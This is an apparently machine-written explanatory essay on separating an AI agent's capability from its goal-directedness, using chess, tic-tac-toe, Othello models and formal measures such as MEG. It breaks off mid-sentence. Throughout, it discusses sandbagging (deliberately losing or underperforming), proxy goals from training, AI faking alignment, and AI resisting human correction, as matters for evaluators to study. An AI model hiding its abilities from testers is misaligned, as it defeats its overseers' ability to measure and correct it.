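# Telling an AI agent's capability apart from its pursuit of a goal

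## Knowing a game and trying to win it

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot, and a language model that uses software tools to work through a task. How well an agent does depends partly on its capability, meaning what it can do under conditions that bring out its best. It also depends on its goal-directedness, meaning how fully it uses that capability to pursue a given goal. An evaluation usually yields one score that mixes the two, so a low score doesn't by itself show why the agent failed.

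Suppose four chess players each play the same strong opponent. The beginner badly wants to win but overlooks most threats. The sandbagger (a chess term for someone who loses on purpose, often to get a lower rating and easier opponents) is an expert who wants to lose. The random mover picks legal moves at random. The champion is an expert who wants to win, and scores a fair share of the points. The other three all score zero, and would score zero again in a rematch, so their results can't be used to tell them apart.

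A larger pool of opponents helps somewhat. With enough games, organisers can compute Elo ratings, which predict the score between two players from the difference in their ratings (a lead of 400 points means roughly ten points won for every one lost). In the forum thread *chess elo of random play*, one contributor puts random moves at about 477 Elo, relative to a pool of copies of the engine Stockfish that play some share of their moves at random. Ratings can therefore separate a passable beginner from the random mover. The sandbagger is rated below the random mover, and that rating predicts the sandbagger's results fairly well but greatly underestimates how much chess the sandbagger knows. Another contributor imagines an engine that flips a coin before each game to decide whether to play as Stockfish or as Worstfish, a program that uses Stockfish's evaluations to pick the worst move. This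 engine would score about half the points against either a child or a master, and no single rating fits both results.

### The terms

An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it turns what it observes into actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats an agent as nothing more than such a rule, which assigns a probability to every possible action given the whole history so far. The random mover's policy gives each legal move the same probability. The definition does not depend on how the probabilities come about, so a human pushing buttons on a keyboard would qualify. Testers can record both an agent's return, which is the total reward or score it collects on a task, and its performance, which is what it achieves, whatever the reason.

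Testers have to infer capability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". The protocol matters because the sandbagger plays expert chess when offered a large prize for winning, but not when the prize is withdrawn. A tester who watches only the games without the prize has not measured the most that the sandbagger can do.

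*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The tester picks the goal, so the sandbagger has almost no goal-directedness if the goal is to win, but plenty if the goal is to lose. Under this definition, an agent can also be fully goal-directed on a task it does badly. In one of the paper's tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can learn the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements. A model that measures poorly will pick the wrong blocks but may still be doing all it can, so Everitt and colleagues compare its performance with what its abilities would allow rather than with a perfect tower.

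Capabilities and tendencies also behave differently as they grow. More capability should never hurt, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the 50% chance is worth $15, the certain sum $10 and the long shot $5. A reckless agent goes for the $500, a timid one takes the $10, and neither need have got the arithmetic wrong. In a standard statistical model of test-taking, the probability of success is

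$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply the odds change near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one and rescale the product, so that success is likely only inside a band. They then pushed six families of language models towards and away from tendencies such as risk aversion. Capability and tendency together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. Risk aversion is not the same thing as goal-directedness, but the result does suggest that a measure of ability leaves out something that matters for what a model will do.

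### Losing while trying to win

One popular way to attribute goals relies on prediction. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if treating it as having one gives accurate and efficient predictions of its behaviour. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, accepts this account but argues that a system can have a goal without being predicted to achieve it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped aiming to win, since only its opponent had changed. A bad human Go player usually loses too, and to Shimi seems no less goal-directed than a strong one who keeps winning.

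The forum post *Goal-directedness* shows how inferring an agent's goal from its results can go wrong. If a chess player loses more often than it wins, "trying to lose" may fit its record better than "trying to win". The same reasoning would imply that a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap wanted to be there.

Shimi adds a proviso: "play badly enough and it becomes debatable whether you're even trying to win". According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021), accounts that infer goals from behaviour also generally require some minimum competence, because a hopeless agent's behaviour cannot reveal its goal. Above that minimum, they attribute the difference between a good chess player and a bad one to beliefs and treat both players as having the same goal. Accounts that look for goals in an agent's internal workings don't require this minimum.

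It is hard to say how much competence is enough. Shimi proposed a measure called focus. To apply it, one trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward), rewarding it for reaching the goal, and collects every policy it passes through during training, including the poor early ones. A system has high focus if its own policy is close to one in the collection. But training can start from any policy, so if policies with no training count, the collection can include any policy, even the sandbagger's. The measure therefore needs a minimum amount of training, which makes it depend on skill again. In the comments, Shimi abandoned the threshold he had first suggested and had no replacement.

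A commenter called Pattern asked whether competence was the right word: "Competence, or knowledge?" A player that cannot learn the rules may still have winning as its goal, but knowing that goal lets an observer predict little except that the player will keep playing. Another commenter, xuan, divided competence into how well an agent searches for a plan and how much it searches. A gifted player may not bother to look ahead, while a poor one may find the right move after searching for an hour. "Bad at chess" can therefore mean that a player doesn't know the rules, knows them but sees little of what follows from them, or could see more but doesn't take the time. Only the last of these looks like not trying, and even that player may just be short of time.

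### Knowledge and goals together

Decades earlier, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had explained how knowledge and goals combine. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) proposed describing an agent only by what it knows, what it wants and what actions it can take, without reference to its circuits or program. (Scholars usually cite the 1982 printing in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.) Under a single law, the principle of rationality, an agent selects an action when it knows that the action will bring about one of its goals. On this view, knowledge is "a potential for generating action", and it generates action only when the agent has a goal.

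Suppose a queen can safely capture a rook. The champion sees the capture and makes it, wanting to win. The sandbagger knows just as much but wants to lose, and so leaves the rook alone. Knowing what these two players know is therefore not enough to predict either move. Knowing a player's goal is not enough either, since the beginner also wants to win but misses the capture and pushes a pawn. No combination of knowledge and goals predicts the random mover's next move, which requires the program and its random numbers. Newell expected such cases. He wrote that descriptions in terms of knowledge and goals have a "radical incompleteness", by which he meant that whole ranges of behaviour may make sense only at the level of the program.

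Using the principle in reverse, to infer an agent's knowledge and goal from its behaviour, is harder because different combinations of the two can explain the same move. Leaving the rook alone is equally consistent with an agent that wants to win but missed the capture and one that saw the capture but wants to lose. Newell thought observers could manage this because goals are fairly stable, observers can infer them from behaviour, and human adults can sometimes state them. An observer can also study the same board as the agent and work out what there is to know about it.

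That last step assumes that the agent sees what the observer sees. Newell credits an agent with everything that follows logically from what it knows. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so anyone who had learnt them would count as knowing perfect play. He concedes that the approximation is poor in some cases, such as a person who has had only a short time to study a new set of mathematical axioms. In a hard game, though, every player has too little time on every move to work out all that follows from the rules. Much of the skill in chess is the ability to work out the rules' consequences in the time available, and a description that leaves out processing can't account for it. Pattern's question, competence or knowledge, therefore has no clear answer in these terms.

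### A definition that merges the two

Legg and Hutter, by contrast, defined intelligence in terms of goals. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at a sentence that AI researchers still quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A sandbagger can be highly intelligent under this definition, since losing can be a goal too. One of the definitions they drew on, from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, is explicitly about a person's skill in getting whatever they want.

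The merger comes with the mathematics. To test any machine at all, including one that understands no language, they need a way to convey the goal, and they use a reward signal. The agent's goal is then simply to collect as much reward as possible. The intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

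The formal definition replaces the "ability" of the English sentence with V, the reward the agent actually collects. A low V counts equally against an agent that could not do better and one that had no interest in doing so. Legg and Hutter were aware of this, and they describe the agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, except for agents "actively trying to perform badly". An agent that reliably avoids rewards would have to understand its environment well, yet it scores lower than one that acts at random.

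Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no objective, or no desire to act, might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they argue that its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". This is fair for an agent that never applies its knowledge under any conditions. It is much less persuasive for the sandbagger, who plays well as soon as there is a prize for winning. Unused ability also has some practical consequence in an AI system that people can prompt, retrain or repurpose, since someone may find the conditions that bring it out. Legg and Hutter also mention that a test based on reward confounds solving the task with working out what the task is, a problem familiar from animal experiments. An agent may get a low score even though it would have done well had it known what the tester wanted.

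### Why the difference matters

An agent that lacks a skill needs more training, better tools or an easier task. More training in the skill is mostly no help to an agent that has it but does not apply it. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, so those models did not need more training in estimating heights. An agent that pursues some other goal is harder still to fix, because further training in skill may only make it better at pursuing that goal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where alignment is about an assistant's motives, "not about their knowledge or ability". An assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person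 wants is aligned with that person, even if the assistant misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect.

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on a system having both skill and steady pursuit of a goal. To work against human correction for months, a system would have to be good at anticipating people and stick to one aim the whole time. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe means towards a long-term goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any scenario in which a system successfully adapts to human opposition must explain why the system would have the abilities to do so. It adds that proofs that optimal policies tend to seek power in certain mathematical models do not establish that trained systems follow those policies. Evidence of skill is therefore not evidence of steady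 pursuit, unless greater skill makes pursuit steadier, which experiments would have to test. Some harm requires neither, since a system can make an error with very large consequences without planning against anyone.

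## How a chess engine and a trained network differ

If a champion chess engine is classical, meaning that people wrote it by hand, a programmer can make it deliberately play below its ability by editing a few lines of code. Such an engine has three main parts. The move generator contains the rules and lists the legal moves in any position. The search follows those moves, the opponent's replies and so on, several turns ahead. The evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. IBM's engineers built versions of all three into the chess chip for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

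Most of the work goes into the search. A typical position offers about 38 moves, according to the course page *Gary K.Kasparov*, so looking one half-move further multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the engine skips lines that cannot affect its choice. The aim takes up almost no space by comparison. It consists of the scores for finished games, such as 1 for giving checkmate and −1 for suffering it. The engine chooses its move by a procedure called minimax, which assigns each position s a value

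$$V(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{where the search stops} \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the engine's turn} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn,} \end{cases}$$

where e is the evaluation function and s′ ranges over the positions one legal move away.

If the programmer puts a minus sign in front of e, the engine heads for positions in which it gets checkmated. It still makes only legal moves and looks just as far ahead. But with the minus sign alone, the search treats the opponent as trying to lose too. To make the engine lose on purpose to an opponent who wants to win, the programmer should keep the original scores and have the search take the minimum on both players' turns.

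Only the scores for finished games reverse this neatly. The search rarely reaches the end of a game, so the evaluation function also scores unfinished positions by the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and other signs of who is likely to win. Reversing these scores doesn't always work, because extra pieces can help a player who wants to lose. In a selfmate, a type of chess problem where White must force Black to deliver checkmate, White usually needs plenty of them. Some of a classical engine's knowledge is therefore tied to the aim of winning, but the programmer can find that part and rewrite it.

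### When three in a row loses

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a reversal can be followed move by move. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two players. One uses the rules to find the best move by minimax, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table lists the moves minimax would choose, the two play identically in ordinary games.

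Suppose it is X's turn in this position, with the empty squares numbered:

| X | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Under the ordinary rules, minimax gives square 3 the highest score because it completes the top row and wins. The table also lists square 3. If the rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, minimax finds that square 3 loses immediately. Square 6 loses more slowly, because O replies at 7 and X eventually has to take square 3. Squares 7, 8 and 9 each lead to a draw if both sides play well, so the minimax player picks one of those. The table still lists square 3, so the player using it loses immediately. Shah writes that this player will lose to any minimally competent opponent.

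The minimax player adapts only because someone gives it the new rule. The rules of tic-tac-toe define what counts as winning, so one could say either that the player's aim has been reversed or that it has the same aim and new information. Either way, someone can put the new rule into the program directly, but can change the table only by replacing its entries one by one.

Shah concludes that people attribute a goal to an agent to predict what it will do in new circumstances. "Trying to win" predicts the minimax player's moves under both rules, but the table player's moves under only one. Shah excludes goals like "follow the table", which could always be attributed to the table player, but admits to having no theory of where to draw the line. A commenter adds that some goal determined which of the possible moves went into the table, but that this goal need not be inside the player.

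### What training leaves in a network

AlphaZero, the self-taught program, is partly an engine and partly a trained network. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues used it to explore nine changes to the rules of chess. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game. A hand-written search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine first and v to judge the positions they lead to. The rules are in ordinary code, but the program's knowledge of what makes a position good or bad is in the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts.

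One of the nine changes turned stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, from a draw into a win for the player who forces it. A classical engine would need one score changed, and perhaps some tuning. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for every variant, with a million training steps each. They did not test how well an old network could be adapted, but no single edit would be enough, because much of the chess knowledge in such a value network is in a form specific to one goal. A value of 0 may mean that the game will certainly end in stalemate, or that a win and a loss are equally likely. Under the new rule, the first position is worth 1 to the side forcing the stalemate, and the second is still worth 0. The network's output does not distinguish them, because it combines what will probably happen and how much that is worth in one number. Reversing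 the sign of v would not produce a good sandbagger either. The estimates are for games in which both sides play to win, and the move probabilities would still make the search try moves that help with winning first.

A network that chooses actions without any hand-written search is harder still to take apart. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action a in a situation s, collects a return R, and the training program changes the weights θ by

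$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here π is the probability that the network gave to that action, and α sets the size of the step. A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return affects how far the weights move, but the network need not store the return or any description of what earned it. The update might make rewarded actions more likely by improving the network's representation of the game, strengthening a habit or changing the network's goal, and the formula has no separate terms for these.

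The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes the objective a system was designed or selected to do well at from the goals the system itself has. Insects help to maintain complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, without any insect needing to want a society. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. They may have been good at winning without understanding that winning was the objective or how their actions contributed to it.

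Training can thus produce habits without any stored goal, and the tic-tac-toe table is the extreme case. Such habits tend to fail in situations that did not come up in the training games. Shah gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself. Anyone who knows this can predict that it has not met certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Assuming only that "it wants to win" would not have led to this prediction.

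Training can also produce a goal that differs from the intended one. Suppose that in every training game the side that captured more pieces also won. An agent aiming to capture pieces and an agent aiming to win would earn the same rewards, so training would not favor either. Their behavior would differ only when winning required sacrificing pieces. Ngo gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for gathering resources in training and comes to pursue as many resources as possible. Experimenters have deliberately produced simpler proxy goals of this kind in video games.

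### The Othello model

Training can also give a network detailed knowledge of a game without any pressure to win it. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, flip any opposing discs they enclose, and try to end with the most discs of their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. Each of the 60 playable squares was a word in its vocabulary, and its task was to predict the next word.

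They used one set of about 140,000 championship games, whose players presumably wanted to win, and another of 20 million training games made of random legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that this differs from the training of AlphaZero, which learns to play strategic moves. For the model trained on random games, a brilliant move and a terrible one were equally good predictions as long as both were legal.

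| Training | Share of top predictions that were illegal |
|---|---|
| None | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% |

Memorised games cannot explain the last result. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on the full range of games rose only to 0.02%.

The model seems to have learned to keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the model's predictions with the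 legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had also learned the board's layout.

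So the model trained on random games has learned a good deal about Othello but has no tendency to win. A match against a strong player would be almost useless for measuring how well it tracks the board. The model trained on championship games is a less clear case. Its predictions depend on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, as expected of a model that imitates experts. Its moves may therefore look like attempts to win, although it was trained only to predict the experts' moves.

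Knowledge acquired without the goal of winning can still be shaped by the training task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested what knowledge Othello models use when they learn a new task. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few examples, and checked how the models labelled the rest. A model that relies on its knowledge of boards should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. A transformer (the type of network that Li and colleagues used) trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

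The models tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is consistent with the probe results, since a network can contain information without relying on it when it learns a new task. A model trained on planetary orbits failed in a similar way. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but after further training to predict the forces on planets, its outputs implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

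### What success at many goals requires

The Othello model shows that a network can have knowledge without having a goal of winning. A mathematical result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that reliable success at many goals does require knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. They define a world model as the probabilities of what happens next after each action in each state, which is more than a representation of the current state, such as the Othello model's representation of the board.

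They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state fully and does not act at random. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The longest sequence in a goal is its depth. Finally, for every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

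$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, goals of depth 51 determine the probability to within about 0.11, and goals of depth 201 to within about 0.05. As long as δ is below 1, even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The agent may still know little about rare events, because the error can be large relative to a small probability.

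In the proof, the experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.3, which the experimenter doesn't know. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a 62% chance of success, but when r is 3, "at most 3" is better, at 65%. A perfect robot therefore switches at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate rougher. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model, and each probability takes only about as many goals as there are values of r.

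Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at goals for the very next step, because such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the goals got deeper, at roughly the rate the theorem gives.

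Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully see their surroundings, if δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world.

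An agent with one goal needs less information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment learns from being told the best policy for it. With n states (not the depth n above) and m actions, there are $m^n$ fixed policies. Each is best in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is best provides n log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. The figure is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states. A perfect policy for avoiding a reward therefore carries as much information about the environment as a perfect policy for collecting it, just as a measure of capability should ideally give the same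 score to a champion and an equally skilled player who loses on purpose.

None of this shows that a trained network has the separate parts of a chess engine. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but they note that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem does imply that an agent that succeeds at many varied, many-step goals must have learned how its environment works. But finding such knowledge in a network does not show that the network pursues anything. Ngo suspects that understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. Ngo also suspects that even systems trained by reinforcement learning may not become very goal-directed if their main task is answering questions.

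### Clean and messy goals

In many arguments about advanced AI, people nevertheless describe a system as if it were a chess engine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls this picture "clean" goal-directedness. The system stores its goal separately, and its beliefs, skills and reasoning serve whatever goal is stored there. In "messy" goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are abilities or beliefs. Further training could give a clean system a new goal by replacing the stored one, but it might have to change habits, tastes and patterns of attention throughout a messy system.

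People can often do a decent job of a task they have never done before, so they must have some general ability to reason towards whatever goal they are given. Carlsmith expects AI systems that match humans across many tasks to have it too. In a narrow field, though, rules of thumb are often faster and better. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrencies. Carlsmith places humans somewhere between clean goal-directed reasoning and a messy collection of such rules, and expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain partly messy. He doesn't find the distinction fully clear, since even the cleanest reasoning consists of small computations that don't look goal-directed on their own.

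Messy goals also make ability harder to measure. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better. Bob tries as hard as he can, but he pushes the animals less roughly and is distracted by horror. To measure how much of his ability Bob is using, a tester must first decide whether his compassion limits what he can do or what he is willing to do.

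## Choosing a candidate goal and what behaviour can show about it

Before testing how hard an agent is trying, a tester has to pick a goal to test for, called the candidate goal. The agent may turn out to have a different goal or none. Bob, for example, may be trying to keep his job, earn money for animal charities or spare the animals pain, and the same day's work would look wholehearted if judged against one of these goals and half-hearted if judged against another. For a chess player, the obvious candidate is winning, but a tester could equally test for losing, drawing, capturing pieces or ending the game quickly.

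Every agent maximises some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Asking whether an agent maximises one is a common way to ask whether it pursues any goal at all. This would be easier than choosing a specific goal to test for, but it can't distinguish one agent from another.

### Every agent maximises something

Take any policy π that picks one action a after each history h of observations and actions, and define

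$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ picks } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, and no policy can collect more. The player who looks up tic-tac-toe moves in a table therefore maximises the function that rewards the listed moves, even after the rule is reversed and those moves lose. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever history actually happened above every other, so even the random mover's game is consistent with maximising something.

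Shah used this point against the argument that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. That argument relies on theorems in decision theory, which show that an observer can describe any agent with suitably consistent preferences as maximising expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply in two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function is not enough to make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that the theorems still give some reason to expect goal-directed systems. This dispute is about which systems are likely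 to exist. A tester who already has a record of one system's behaviour learns nothing about that system from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because every system does.

Tests therefore restrict which utility functions count. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) let the tester leave the agent's own actions out of the function, so that it can reward standing on a certain square but not turning left. They mention a penalty for complicated functions as an alternative. This would favour "deliver checkmate", which takes a line to write down, over "play exactly these moves", which takes a full table of moves. A tester can also consider only a few goals listed in advance. Any of these restrictions can exclude the trivial function, but it can also exclude the agent's real goal. For example, an agent that cares about playing in a certain style may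 look aimless if the tester's functions mention only final positions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett's idea is that a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a number. They compare how well a tester can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the candidate goal with how well the tester can predict them by assuming that it acts at random. In their running example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

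"The mouse wants cheese" does not yet predict how often the mouse will go the right way, since it might be good or bad at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole family of model policies. For each average utility that any policy could achieve, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it (the one with maximum entropy, hence the name). The model then assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

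$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}.$$

At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random. As β grows, it goes to the cheese more and more reliably, and when β is negative, it tends to run the other way. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π towards a utility function U is the advantage over random guessing of whichever member of the family predicts π best:

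$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here Π_U is the family, the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, Pa_D is the information the agent has when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options.

Random guessing between two options gives each a probability of ½, whose natural logarithm is −0.693. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

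| How often the agent picks the better action | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0. Its next move is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict it.

As the last two rows show, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense, because the score reflects how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. To tell the two mice apart, a tester can use a variant they suggest, which makes the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

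The score is unfair to weak players, even though the family covers every level of competence. Imagine two players who each choose the better of two moves 60% of the time. One is doing its best but can barely tell the moves apart, while the other could choose correctly every time but rarely tries. Both score 0.02, almost the same as an agent that picks at random. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They tested policies that made the best move except when they moved at random, which ranged from 10% to 90% of the time, and the score fell towards zero as the randomness increased. So MEG still mixes capability with goal-directedness, which is why Everitt and colleagues' later measure first estimates what the agent is able to do.

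The score also depends on the task. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in the grid, the best policy's score fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Scores also add up over decisions, so a player who chooses correctly 60% of the time would score about 2.0 over 100 separate two-way choices, more than a perfect player would score on one. Comparing scores is therefore informative only between agents on the same task.

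A tester with no single candidate in mind can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. In the grid, this score stayed high even when the target was large, because the best policy headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, an agent with a goal for next week will also appear to have one for tomorrow. A high score therefore does not show whether the agent wants the candidate goal for its own sake or as a means to something else.

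### Comparing goals with habits

Random movement is an easy baseline to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a harder one, a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of the system. In their terms, an observer who describes a system by such a rule treats it as a device, and one who describes it by what it is trying to achieve treats it as an agent. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

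$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where M_g is the average probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the devices.

One test of this method used an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent description assumes that the object heads for one of the balloons and makes some proportion of mistakes. The device description assumes that it reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the object went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. An object that turned right whenever it met a wall also counted as a device, although its behaviour could be described as wanting to avoid walls. Another object took 66 steps to reach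 a balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still about 100,000 times as probable, because no simple reaction rule explained the route as well. This method therefore counts inefficient behaviour as goal-directed more readily than MEG does, at least when the goal is hard to reach by accident. An object that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, but only because the method has no third category.

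The result can depend on which goals the observer allows for. In one run, the object set off towards the magenta balloon, gave up before reaching it and went to the green one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent had to stick to one balloon, the device description fitted these moves better. When they allowed an agent to change its mind occasionally, the agent description fitted the same moves much better.

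Something can be an agent in this sense without having a stored goal. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves without search, only reacts to the board. Orseau and colleagues still think describing the network as an agent is natural, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do without a candidate goal. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for some reward, using the ratio

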